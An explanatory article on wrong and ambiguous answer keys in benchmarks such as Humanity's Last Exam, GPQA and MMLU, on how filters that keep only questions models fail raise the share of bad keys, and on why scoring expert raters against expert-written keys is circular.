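# Errors in expert-written answer keys and the circularity of expert validation

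## Answer keys and how expert raters are scored against them

An answer key is the recorded answer to a question, which a grader uses to mark responses right or wrong. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use questions with keys to measure how much a model knows and to test the people they pay to judge a model's work. On subjects such as chemistry or advanced mathematics, specialists write the keys and other specialists approve them. Auditors have rechecked several well-known sets of questions and found that some of the recorded answers are wrong. These errors can affect the experts' scores as well as the models', because a test counts a response as right only if it matches the key. They therefore also bear on the case for paying experts, which depends on experts being right more often than other people.

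A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions on which researchers compare models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding; Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic disciplines. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it as a harder test when leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. FrontierMath (Glazer and colleagues, 2024) is a set of advanced mathematics problems written by experts.

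### What a preference label is

A rater is someone a developer or data company pays to judge or compare answers, often to supply training data for a model. Commonly, the rater reads a question and two answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a study of machine-written surveys of academic topics, each expert compared 50 pairs of texts, shown side by side with nothing to show which system had written which, and chose "A is Better", "Tie" or "B is Better" for each pair. Some datasets include more detail. MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, also records the time each rater spent, whether the preference was clear or slight, and separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

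Developers ask for comparisons because comparing is less work than writing. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of the field, says that for book summaries and factual questions, writing a correct reference answer takes much more labour than choosing the better of two answers. Raters can also agree more often when comparing than when scoring on a scale. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), raters agreed with each other on 57.3% of labels when they compared two messages directly, but on only 44.2% when they scored each message separately, partly because separate scores produced more ties.

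Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a program that takes a text and returns a single number as its score. *SuperHF* (2023) describes this training, which uses pairs (a, b) in which a person preferred a to b and adjusts the program so that a's score, R(a), is higher than b's, R(b). The usual rule passes the difference between the scores through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result, σ(R(a) − R(b)), represents the probability that a person would prefer a. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Developers next train the language model itself to produce answers with high scores. If a rater prefers the wrong answer to a chemistry question, this process pushes the language model slightly towards the wrong chemistry.

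### Why developers pay specialists

Someone without training in chemistry can tell whether an answer is fluent and well organised, but often not whether it is correct. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that skilled people from outside the relevant field chose the recorded answer on 34% of GPQA questions, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with free use of the web. Blind guessing would give 25%, and people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field reached 65%.

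Developers pay high hourly rates for specialists' time. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts and gave its average as $86, Fortune (2026) reported in January. By August, the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports rates of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. Researchers pay similar rates. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) recruited its experts through the company Surge AI at $250 an hour, and named finding people who could label hard questions accurately as a key challenge.

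### Why open-ended answers do not reveal a rater's accuracy

A developer cannot tell from raters' ordinary work how often they are right. The Multimodal RewardBench team hired people to judge long, free-form answers because no ground truth (the field's term for the correct label) existed for them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early demonstration of training on comparisons, had already warned that its questions to raters "do not have unambiguous ground truth". When its authors chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

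Experts also disagree, both with each other and with non-experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines this in MultiPref, where every comparison has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting cases where one chose a winner and the other a tie. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats that figure as a minimum because unanimous cases are probably easier. The choice of rater clearly changes the label, but the data cannot show whether the experts' labels are better, because MultiPref has no answer key to establish which group, if either, is right.

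Some researchers conclude that such judgments should have no answer key. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists who co-wrote the paper each made 1,050 judgments of conversations. They mostly agreed but sometimes reasonably disagreed, so the paper argues against scoring models as though expert labels were the truth. This argument is persuasive for empathy but much less so for chemistry, where one of two answers often contains a false statement and the only problem is that nobody has recorded which one.

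### The substitute test

The usual way round the problem is to test the raters on something else. The developer collects questions that have an answer key, gives them to the raters without the key, and counts how often each rater's answer matches it. The share of matches is the rater's measured accuracy. A group of non-experts answers the same questions, and the accuracy of the experts minus the accuracy of the non-experts is the expert advantage. On GPQA, with the figures above, it is 65 − 34 = 31 percentage points. (Discounting problems that the experts identified in retrospect lifts their figure to 74%, but to subtract 34 from that would set an adjusted number against an unadjusted one.)

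Smaller versions of the test serve to screen raters. In the vaccine study, crowdworkers who wanted to give preference labels first took a three-question entrance exam. Experts had labelled the questions, which were chosen to be fairly easy, and a single wrong answer excluded a worker.

Even when every key is right, a rater's accuracy on short questions is only indirect evidence of the quality of their preference labels, because judging someone else's long answer is a different skill. A chemist may pick the right option out of four and still miss a slip halfway through two pages of reasoning. Another may see at once that an argument fails, even though they could not have produced the answer unaided. The more the test resembles the rating work, the better the evidence.

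### One invented question, from author to score

In a made-up example, a chemist submits the question "How many stereoisomers does 2,3-dichlorobutane have?" Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. The 2,3-dichlorobutane molecule is a chain of four carbon atoms with a chlorine atom on each of the middle two. Each middle carbon allows two arrangements, so the chemist multiplies two by two, writes a short explanation and records 4 as the answer key.

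Multiplying gives the right count for many molecules, but for this one it gives 4 when the correct answer is 3. The two halves of the chain are alike, so one of the four combinations is the same as another turned end to end.

A second chemist reviews the question, recalls the same rule, finds that the explanation hangs together and approves it. The question goes into the test. A rater, also a chemist, answers 3. The grader compares 3 with 4 and marks the rater wrong. A non-expert who has found the multiplication rule on a website answers 4 and gets the mark. (Few working chemists would stumble on a question this easy. Its merit is that a reader can check it with a pencil.)

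A key error is a case like this one, in which the recorded answer is wrong. A rater's true accuracy is the share of questions the rater answers correctly, regardless of the key. Suppose a hypothetical test has 20 questions, the other 19 are correctly keyed, and the rater answers 15 of those correctly. The rater has given 16 correct answers but received 15 marks, so true accuracy is 80% and measured accuracy is 75%. The same key error makes the non-expert's measured accuracy one question too high. The developer's records contain only the measured figures, and nobody could work out the true ones without knowing which key was wrong.

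### Ambiguous questions and grading mistakes

A rater can unfairly lose a mark when the key is sound but the question is ambiguous. Suppose a question asks how many forms of 2,3-dichlorobutane a chemist can separate. Two of the three forms are mirror images of each other and boil at the same temperature, so ordinary distillation yields at most two portions, while a method that distinguishes left-handed molecules from right-handed ones yields three. Both 2 and 3 are defensible answers, and changing the number in the key would not help because the question doesn't specify the separation method.

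Or suppose that the question is clear, the key is 3, and the rater types "three, counting the mirror-image pair as two". A program that looks for an exact match with the character 3 makes a grading mistake by rejecting this correct answer. Under HLE's instructions, reviewers had to double-check that a model's answer was really wrong, because the exact-match feature sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

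HLE's published scores come from a more flexible grader, the language model o3-mini, which accepts equivalent forms of an answer, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Under its instructions, it must compare the response with the key and may not solve the problem or argue for any other answer. This makes marking consistent, but it also means that errors in the key lead to errors in the scores. If the key is 4 but the correct answer is 3, a grader that follows these instructions will fail every chemist who answers 3, even if the same model would have answered 3 when asked the question directly.

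When Phan and colleagues invited the public to report faults in HLE, they listed errors in the label separately from major errors in the question statement. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Some writers of HLE's multiple-choice questions wanted the most plausible of the options, and a reviewer who expects a flawless answer may call such a key wrong when the disagreement is really over how to read the question. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A programmer can repair a grader and an editor can reword a question, but correcting a key requires first establishing the right answer.

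### The circle

The chemist who answered 3 may object. The developer can reply that one chemist wrote the key and another approved it. If the rater asks why those two deserve more trust, the developer can point to their degrees, and perhaps to their scores on earlier tests, but yet other chemists wrote the keys to those tests. The rater is therefore scored against a key that rests only on other experts' judgment.

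Researchers commonly treat an expert's labels as the answer key, and they are often open about it. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) used one biomedical expert's labels as its gold standard, and the researchers write that they trusted her judgment throughout. A second expert, a computer scientist, labelled some of the same material. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.788 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, on which 1 is perfect). The researchers used some of the computer scientist's labels to remove workers who performed badly. They also used his or her accuracy against the biomedical expert's labels to estimate the best that non-experts could do. If the biomedical expert had misread a type of case, her mistake would have affected that estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tests models as raters and also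 measures their accuracy against human experts' labels.

Selecting questions by whether experts agree with the key can make expert validation more circular. GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that has become a standard test for new models, keeps only questions that two independent experts answered in agreement with the key and that most non-experts got wrong. This rule removes questions whose key either expert disputed. It also guarantees a gap between experts and non-experts, so those same people's answers on Diamond cannot be used to estimate the size of the expert advantage.

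A typical key is still trustworthy. A chemist's answer to a chemistry question is far more likely to be right than a layperson's, and a second chemist's approval usually makes it more reliable. But the test cannot distinguish a mistaken rater from a mistaken key, because it counts every mismatch as the rater's error. Mismatches are not rare. Reviewers whom Phan and colleagues recruited to check samples of HLE disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of its keys, even after the question writers had a chance to reply.

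Anyone with a molecular model kit can build the four arrangements of 2,3-dichlorobutane and find that two of them are the same, without relying on an expert. For many questions at the edge of a field, no such check is available. HLE deliberately includes some that draw on its contributors' own laboratory experience, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often find these difficult to verify.

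## How experts write and review answer keys, and how mistakes get through

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI ran HLE and published their instructions to reviewers along with the results, so readers can follow a question from its author to the finished test. The contributors worked at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or graduate degree holders.

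### What contributors sent in

Each submission had to include the question, the answer, a detailed written solution, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. The material had to be the contributor's own work or a substantial synthesis of published work, and unpublished research was acceptable. Phan and colleagues also ruled out questions that a simple web search could answer. This prevents models from looking up the answer, but it also means reviewers can't check it that way.

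The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Both rewards required a question to be accepted, which depended on the models getting it wrong, so contributors had little financial reason to recheck a question that every model had already failed. However, contributors had to put their names to their questions, which gave them a reputational reason to avoid mistakes.

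### The test against models

Before submission, software put every question to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without an image also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass with one correct response, since a model might guess correctly by luck. GPT-4o marked the responses by comparing them with the contributor's answer.

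At this stage, only the contributor needed to have looked at the question. A model "failed" whenever it disagreed with the contributor, even if the model was right. If a chemist had submitted the 2,3-dichlorobutane question with 4 as its key and all six models had answered 3, the software would have recorded the question as too hard for AI. A careful contributor who sees six models agree on a different answer will probably recheck the key, but one who thinks the question might win $5,000 has a reason not to.

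The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these produced questions that the models failed to answer correctly and that went on to human reviewers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a later version of the paper published in Nature, describes the remaining steps. Reviewers cut the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates, and the organisers and their chosen experts then approved the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

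### What the organisers asked of reviewers

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Phan and colleagues' published instructions support this, with some qualifications.

In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees chose submissions in their own fields, and each question received one to three reviews. The organisers told them to expect a review to take three to five minutes on average, but the paper gives no measured times. They asked reviewers to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, but said that if they lacked the background, or if "it would take more than 5 minutes to solve, that is okay". An appendix repeats that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take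 longer than five minutes.

Reviewers scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) based on its difficulty, its originality and how much revision it needed. A reviewer who doubted the answer could mark the question "Unsure" instead. Reviewers were free to solve the question themselves, but they could give it the highest score without doing so.

In the second round, organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers read each question together with the earlier comments and scored it from 0 to 6, mostly on how interesting and challenging it was. The organisers then made the final choice.

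Reviewing this way was probably the only affordable option. If a review takes five minutes and solving a question takes two hours, reviewing all 13,000 questions once would take about 1,080 hours, and solving them would take 26,000. But this kind of review is a much weaker check than the one behind GPQA Diamond, where two experts had to answer each question themselves.

Phan and colleagues also ran two audits before release, each on a sample of 300 questions. They learned from the first which kinds of question tended to be imprecise, such as open-ended questions, those that relied on rounded numbers, and those from contributors whose submissions reviewers often rejected. They then removed or revised similar questions across the set. After release, they asked the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a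 student flagged an error, the organisers passed the question between the student and its author until they agreed. Errors could still get through, because the samples covered only part of the set and the public reports only the errors that somebody happens to notice.

### Where mistakes come from

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to recheck and repair the test, lists three kinds of fault that earlier readers had raised: ambiguous statements, incorrect answers, and written solutions that do not match the answer. Such faults can get into a key in several ways.

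In the simplest case, the author gets the problem wrong, as the chemist did by multiplying two by two. Specialists make fewer of these mistakes than other people, but few readers may be able to notice one in a question at the edge of a field.

An author may also rely on a source that is out of date, or misread it. One published HLE example asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Bible, according to the latest research by four named scholars, so the correct answer could change when one of them publishes again. The law changes too, and the organisers told reviewers they could add a phrase such as "as of 2024" to a legal question. A sound key can also look wrong to reviewers who don't know an obscure source. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one auditor knew of a decisive source, such as a paper several decades old, that the other auditors had missed.

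Mistakes can also get through when a question's author relies on an assumption without writing it down. One HLE sample question comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. It asks how many "natural cotransformations" there are between two objects, F and G. In the preprint, the question ends there. The Nature version adds a sentence that specifies how to model the structures and what kind of map F and G are. One specialist may supply these conventions without noticing, while another might adopt different ones and reach a different number. The question is then ambiguous, though the key may be correct.

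Some errors are slips in recording an answer the author knew. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of language models on statistics exams, researchers went back to the original exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two errors in the answer key for the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. One answer listed three sampling methods as "simple random, stratified, convenience", when the correct order was stratified, simple random, convenience. Swapping two items looks like a slip, although the writer may have confused the two methods. Auditors of MMLU also found copying errors.

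HLE's procedure allowed mistakes because questions kept changing after they were written. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the author to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options. Reviewers asked authors to reword questions, round to two or three decimals, and replace images with text. Any such edit can change the correct answer while the old key stays in place.

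Whether a reviewer catches a mistake depends partly on whether they solve the question themselves or read the author's solution. A reviewer who solves it may arrive at a different answer, while one who reads the solution starts with the author's assumptions and follows the author's steps. Five minutes of reading should be enough to catch an arithmetic error or a solution that ends with a different number from the key, but a missing step is much harder to see. In the 2,3-dichlorobutane solution, each step given is correct, but the author left out the symmetry of the molecule, and a reader who also forgets it won't notice the mistake.

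### Why keeping the questions that models fail raises the error rate

A failure filter keeps only the questions that current models get wrong. It removes easy questions, as intended, but it also removes correctly keyed questions at a higher rate than wrongly keyed ones. A capable model often matches a correct key because it can answer the question, but it can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake or by luck.

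As an example with invented numbers, suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the other 950 and match the wrong key on 5% of the 50.

| | Soundly keyed | Wrongly keyed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Removed, because the models match the key | 760 | 2.5 | |
| Left after the filter | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |

The error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, although nobody has written any new wrong keys and the filter has removed a few.

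The increase depends on how good the models are. If they solve 95% of the sound questions, only 47.5 of those remain, and half of the surviving questions have wrong keys. A developer who repeats the procedure with a stronger model will therefore get a test with a higher share of errors, even if the contributors are just as careful.

The error rate also depends on how often models repeat the author's mistake. If they match 60% of the wrong keys, perhaps because the same error appears in popular textbooks, 20 wrong keys remain alongside the 190 correct ones, and the error rate is 9.5%. A failure filter discards many mistakes that models share with the author and keeps those only the author makes.

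Human review after the filter can bring the error rate back down. Suppose reviewers reject half of the 47.5 wrong keys and a tenth of the 190 sound questions. The error rate is then about 12%, still more than double what it was before the filter.

The same calculation isn't possible for HLE, because Phan and colleagues do not report an error rate for the questions before the models saw them. The 13,000 questions sent to review are about 19% of the 70,000 attempts, but a contributor could make several attempts with different versions of one question. The organisers also tightened the filter after release by removing questions that a model answered correctly only with web search and whose answers were easy to find. The model's answers to these questions had matched the key, so their keys were probably more accurate than the rest.

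The evidence from text benchmarks is thin. *Beyond Accuracy* found its two key errors by reviewing failed questions, but the researchers did not review the other questions in the same way. *KLEAR* (2026), a project on evaluating models in Korean, classified 5,808 incorrect responses from three existing benchmarks and attributed 342 of them (5.9%) to defective questions, a category that covers wrong keys, ambiguous or duplicate options, and typing errors. These figures count responses, so one defective question may appear several times. A single model's failure was enough for a response to be included, which is a much milder filter than HLE's.

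### A test on photographs

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect directly on images. ImageNet consists of photographs in 1,000 categories, and each photograph's category label serves as its answer key. Two separate teams had already relabelled the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing, so Guo could apply any failure filter to them and count how many of the images it kept had wrong labels.

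The main relabelling found 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Its annotators had drawn a box around each noticeable object, and Guo counted a label as wrong if its category was not among the boxed objects. The other relabelling found 15.7% wrong, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. Guo used 103 publicly available image classifiers as filters, from small older networks to large recent ones.

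A mild filter keeps only the images that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gets wrong. About a quarter of the images remain, and 28% of these have a wrong label. The strictest filter keeps only the images that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group get wrong. It leaves 1,892 images, of which 61% have a wrong label (69% by the other relabelling). The filter is meant to find images of a single, correctly labelled object that every classifier gets wrong, but only 11% of these images fit that description.

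These results match the invented example in direction but not in size. Guo's counts imply that ResNet-50 gave the recorded label for about 81% of the correctly labelled images, close to the 80% assumed above. But it also gave the recorded label for about 41% of the wrongly labelled images, where the example assumed 5%, probably because a classifier trained on ImageNet learns some of the labellers' mistakes. With 41% in place of 5%, the example's error rate would rise from 5% to about 13% instead of 20%. A language model is less likely to have learned one chemist's mistake, so models may match wrong keys in expert-written tests less than 41% of the time, but Guo's image data cannot show whether they do.

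Guo also found that each time a filter halves the number of surviving images, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of about 1.4, whether the filter becomes stricter by adding more classifiers or by showing each classifier more views of the image. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern using one family of classifiers. For filters built from two other families, the curve's predictions differed from the true error rate by only 2.4 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the pattern holds for different models on the same images. It held less well for new images. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 photographs collected by the same procedure, the curve predicted that 46% of the labels would be wrong among images that all 66 classifiers failed, but relabelling showed that 67% were.

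The study has limits. Guo is its only author, and AI coding agents designed, programmed and ran the experiments under Guo's direction and review. Guo had not yet released the code and data when the paper came out. The study covers only images, and Guo's companion paper on the answer keys of text benchmarks is still in preparation.

### Published benchmarks that used a failure filter

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images. Its builders kept images that CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, got wrong in every one of 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo could look up the relabelling for most of these. Of the 5,464 images Guo could look up, 32% had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts, nearly three times the rate in ImageNet as a whole. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. From the other half, which includes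 sketches and photographs from other collections, Guo had one volunteer judge 200 images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and found 41% of those labels wrong.

These errors changed the models' scores less than one might expect. When Guo added the correct categories to the accepted answers and kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only categories that were in the picture and left out images that showed none, accuracy rose only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for correct answers that had been marked wrong, but it also lost credit for wrong answers that had matched the old labels.

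VQA v2 is closer to a test with a written answer key. Its questions are about photographs, such as "What is this man doing?" Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed when fewer than half of the ten people had given it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% of the official answers were disputed. For a given model among the six tested, typically 44% of the questions it failed had disputed answers. Of the questions that all six failed, 66% did.

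A disputed answer is not necessarily wrong. For the question about the man, the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Others wrote "cutting specimen", "science" or "watching", and most of these answers could pass as correct. The increase from 19% to 66% is therefore better evidence that a failure filter selects ambiguous questions than that it selects key errors. Guo also required models to match the official answer exactly, whereas VQA's usual scoring accepts any answer at least three people gave.

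Guo expected the same increase in AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model. Instead, 10.5% of AdVQA questions had disputed answers, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. AdVQA has no official answers, so Guo counted a question as disputed if no more than four of the ten people gave the same answer. The difference is too large to be due to chance. It also held among questions whose answers were not a number or a yes or no, where disagreement is most common.

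The likely reason is that AdVQA's builders had people check each question after the model failed on it. They showed the question and the model's answer to two more people, with a third to break ties, and asked whether the model was wrong and whether the picture contained enough information to answer the question. They kept the question only if at least two people judged it answerable. Guo suggests that this check removed the ambiguous questions, but proposed this explanation only after seeing the result and did not test it. Other explanations are possible, because AdVQA also uses different photographs and people wrote its questions to trick a model.

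ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, is a similar case. Guo's volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could judge, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. After filtering for images the classifier got wrong, the builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects. They also let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories, and Guo found that this lets fewer images pass the filter without raising the share of wrong labels among them.

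Human checking may have kept the number of disputed answers low in AdVQA, but the checking was easy. The extra annotators could compare a short answer with a photograph and see within seconds whether the model was right. To check an answer in HLE, a reviewer would usually have to solve the question, and the organisers excused reviewers from doing so if it would take more than five minutes.

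## What audits of MMLU found

HLE's organisers commissioned new questions, but MMLU consists of existing ones. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses or accompanied Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

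A teacher, textbook author or examination board wrote each MMLU question and its answer, and a student later copied both into a file. Mistakes can enter at either step.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on the test. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile of the original exams where they knew it (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and an educated guess for the rest. Examiners presumably marked those candidates against the original keys, so the estimate doesn't account for any copying mistakes by the students who compiled MMLU. Such mistakes would lower the score of an expert who took MMLU itself.

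### The MMLU-Redux audit

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. The first release, in June 2024, covered only 30 subjects.

The 14 annotators were the paper's own authors. The paper calls them experts, but 14 people can hardly have specialist training in 57 subjects. Each annotator searched the web for the exact wording of a question and its options. If a credible source had it, the annotator compared the source's answer with MMLU's and then decided whether to accept it, even if the two agreed. If no source had it, the annotator looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. An annotator who was still unsure could mark the question "Expert", meaning that it needed someone with more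 knowledge. The published counts have no such category and list all 5,700 questions as either sound or faulty.

The annotators checked, in order, whether the question is clear, whether the options are clear, whether exactly one option answers the question, and whether that option is the one in MMLU's answer key. The possible faults follow, with the share of MMLU that Gema and colleagues estimate each one affects.

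| Fault | Example from MMLU | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" and does not include it | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | An astronomy option that should be 10^16 appears as 1016 | 0.44% |
| No correct option | In a psychology question, 0.12 has turned into 0.42 | 0.62% |
| Several correct options | In a logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is wrong, although both mean "F and L and not C" | 1.54% |
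| Wrong recorded answer | A virology question describes a pandemic, and the key is a different term | 1.42% |
| All faults | | 6.49% |

Gema and colleagues estimated that about 911 of the test's 14,042 questions, or 6.49%, are faulty. The annotators found 338 faulty questions among the 5,700, which is 5.9%. But professional law has 1,534 questions in the test and several subjects have only 100, so the overall estimate weights each of the 57 subjects' rates by the subject's size. Virology's 57% of 166 questions gives about 95 faulty ones, and professional law's 18% of 1,534 gives about 276.

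This makes the estimate sensitive to the sample of 100 law questions, which accounts for nearly a third of it. If the annotators had happened to draw 14 faulty law questions instead of 18, the total would have been about 6.1%. (The paper's text also gives a figure of more than 9%, which dates from the release with 30 subjects. Most of the subjects added later were cleaner.)

Only a minority of these faults are wrong keys. In 1.42% of questions, or about 200, MMLU records one option when another is correct. Including questions with no correct option, for which any recorded answer is wrong, raises the share to 2.04%. Another 2.91% of questions are unclear or have unclear options. Where several options are correct, the recorded answer may be one of them, but people who choose another are marked wrong. The share of wrong keys could be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because annotators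 who classed a question as unclear did not then classify its key.

Gema and colleagues also had three annotators label some of the same questions to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa for whether a question had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Human sexuality includes questions such as what people with liberal attitudes to premarital sex "are likely to" do, so the lower agreement there is unsurprising.

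### Virology, and two kinds of wrong key

Virology had by far the highest error rate. Of its 100 sampled questions, 33 had a wrong recorded answer, 14 were unclear, 2 had unclear options, 4 had no correct option and 4 had several correct ones.

One virology question asks for the current best option for preventing future outbreaks of Ebola. The choices are to rebuild medical infrastructure and train staff, to diagnose cases early with molecular kits, to develop vaccines, or to send in army teams from the European Union and the United States. MMLU's answer key lists the army teams as correct. The question comes from a quiz that accompanies the textbook *Human Virology*, which gives a different, correct answer, so the mistake appeared somewhere between the quiz and the MMLU file. Gema and colleagues think most of the wrong answers in the virology key arose this way, because many belong to simple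 questions that a textbook author would be unlikely to get wrong. They infer this from the pattern and do not trace every case.

In college chemistry, 21 of the 100 recorded answers were wrong, and some did not match their source. Some questions lost the correct answer, the fifth option, when the list was cut to four. Questions that ran over several lines in the source sometimes lost their last option because part of the question had become option A. In electrical engineering and high-school statistics, answers were extracted incorrectly from a website.

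Other mistakes were already in the source. The logic question with two equivalent formulas comes from a publisher's website, and Gema and colleagues say in an appendix that faulty copying does not explain the errors in that subject. In abstract algebra they found several answers that were "simply incorrect". A few more depended on whether a ring, a type of algebraic structure, must have a multiplicative identity. Modern authors usually assume it must, but the keys were written on the assumption that it need not.

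A copying error is relatively easy to catch. Anyone who finds the original can see that the answers differ, and an expert who hasn't seen it will usually notice that the recorded answer is absurd, as a panel of virologists would with the army teams. An error that the experts made themselves is harder to catch, because the source contains the same wrong answer. In the 2,3-dichlorobutane example, if a textbook correctly gives 3 and a student types 4, an annotator can find the mistake by looking up the textbook. If the textbook itself says 4, the two records agree, and the annotator must know some chemistry to doubt them.

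Gema and colleagues told their annotators to use their own judgment even when a source confirmed the key, so the audit could catch errors in the source as well as copying errors. But with so few specialists, it was probably much better at catching copying errors, so its figures are a more reliable measure of students' transcription errors than of exam writers' mistakes. MMLU's error rate is therefore a poor guide to tests such as HLE, whose contributors wrote their own questions and keys. Those tests have fewer opportunities for copying errors and more for mistakes that can't be found by checking an original.

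Gema and colleagues also found questions that no specialist could answer from the wording alone. The law questions assume American law without naming a jurisdiction, and the accounting questions assume American practice. One reputable source supports MMLU's answer to a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, but another contradicts it.

### Scores and rankings in 2024

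Gema and colleagues compared models' scores on all the questions in a subject with their scores on only those that the annotators judged sound. They did not correct the wrong keys. The models were the leading ones of 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In virology, ten models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions and between 86% and 93% on those without errors, so their low scores were due more to the answer key than to gaps in their knowledge of viruses. In college chemistry, the range rose from 53–65% to 64–76% when the flawed questions were excluded. In professional law, the scores barely changed, and some fell.

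The paper puts more emphasis on the changes in ranking. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, rose from 16th in virology to first. However, it was 16th among all the models on a public leaderboard and first among only the ten in the study. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 virology questions were sound. The best models answered 40 of them correctly and the worst answered 37, and a difference of three questions is weak grounds for preferring one model to another.

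The reported change in GPT-4's score on human sexuality cannot be right. The score supposedly fell from 91% on all the questions to 43% on the sound ones, but a model with 91 correct answers out of 100 must have at least 74 among the 83 sound questions, which is 89%. (If the first score covers all 131 questions in the subject, the minimum is about 85%.) Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rises just as implausibly, from 37% to 94%. Probably either the two scores come from different runs of the models or the table contains a mistake, and in both cases these changes are not evidence about MMLU's keys.

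In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and sometimes better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised MMLU's answers during training, since a model that reasons correctly should not match a wrong key. Memorisation may be part of the explanation, but most of the faulty questions in these subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) had several correct options rather than a wrong key. A model can match the recorded answer to such a question without having memorised it, although it should lose some marks by choosing another correct option.

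Gema and colleagues also tried to find the faults automatically, which would have let them cover the 8,342 test questions that nobody had re-examined. They gave four models of the time a question, its options and its key, and asked whether anything was wrong. Claude 3 Opus did best when it was also given passages retrieved from web text. It then flagged about 84% of the faulty questions, but also so many sound ones that its F1 score, which penalises false alarms, was 28 out of 100. They concluded that the models were not good enough to produce a clean dataset.

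### A wider check in 2026

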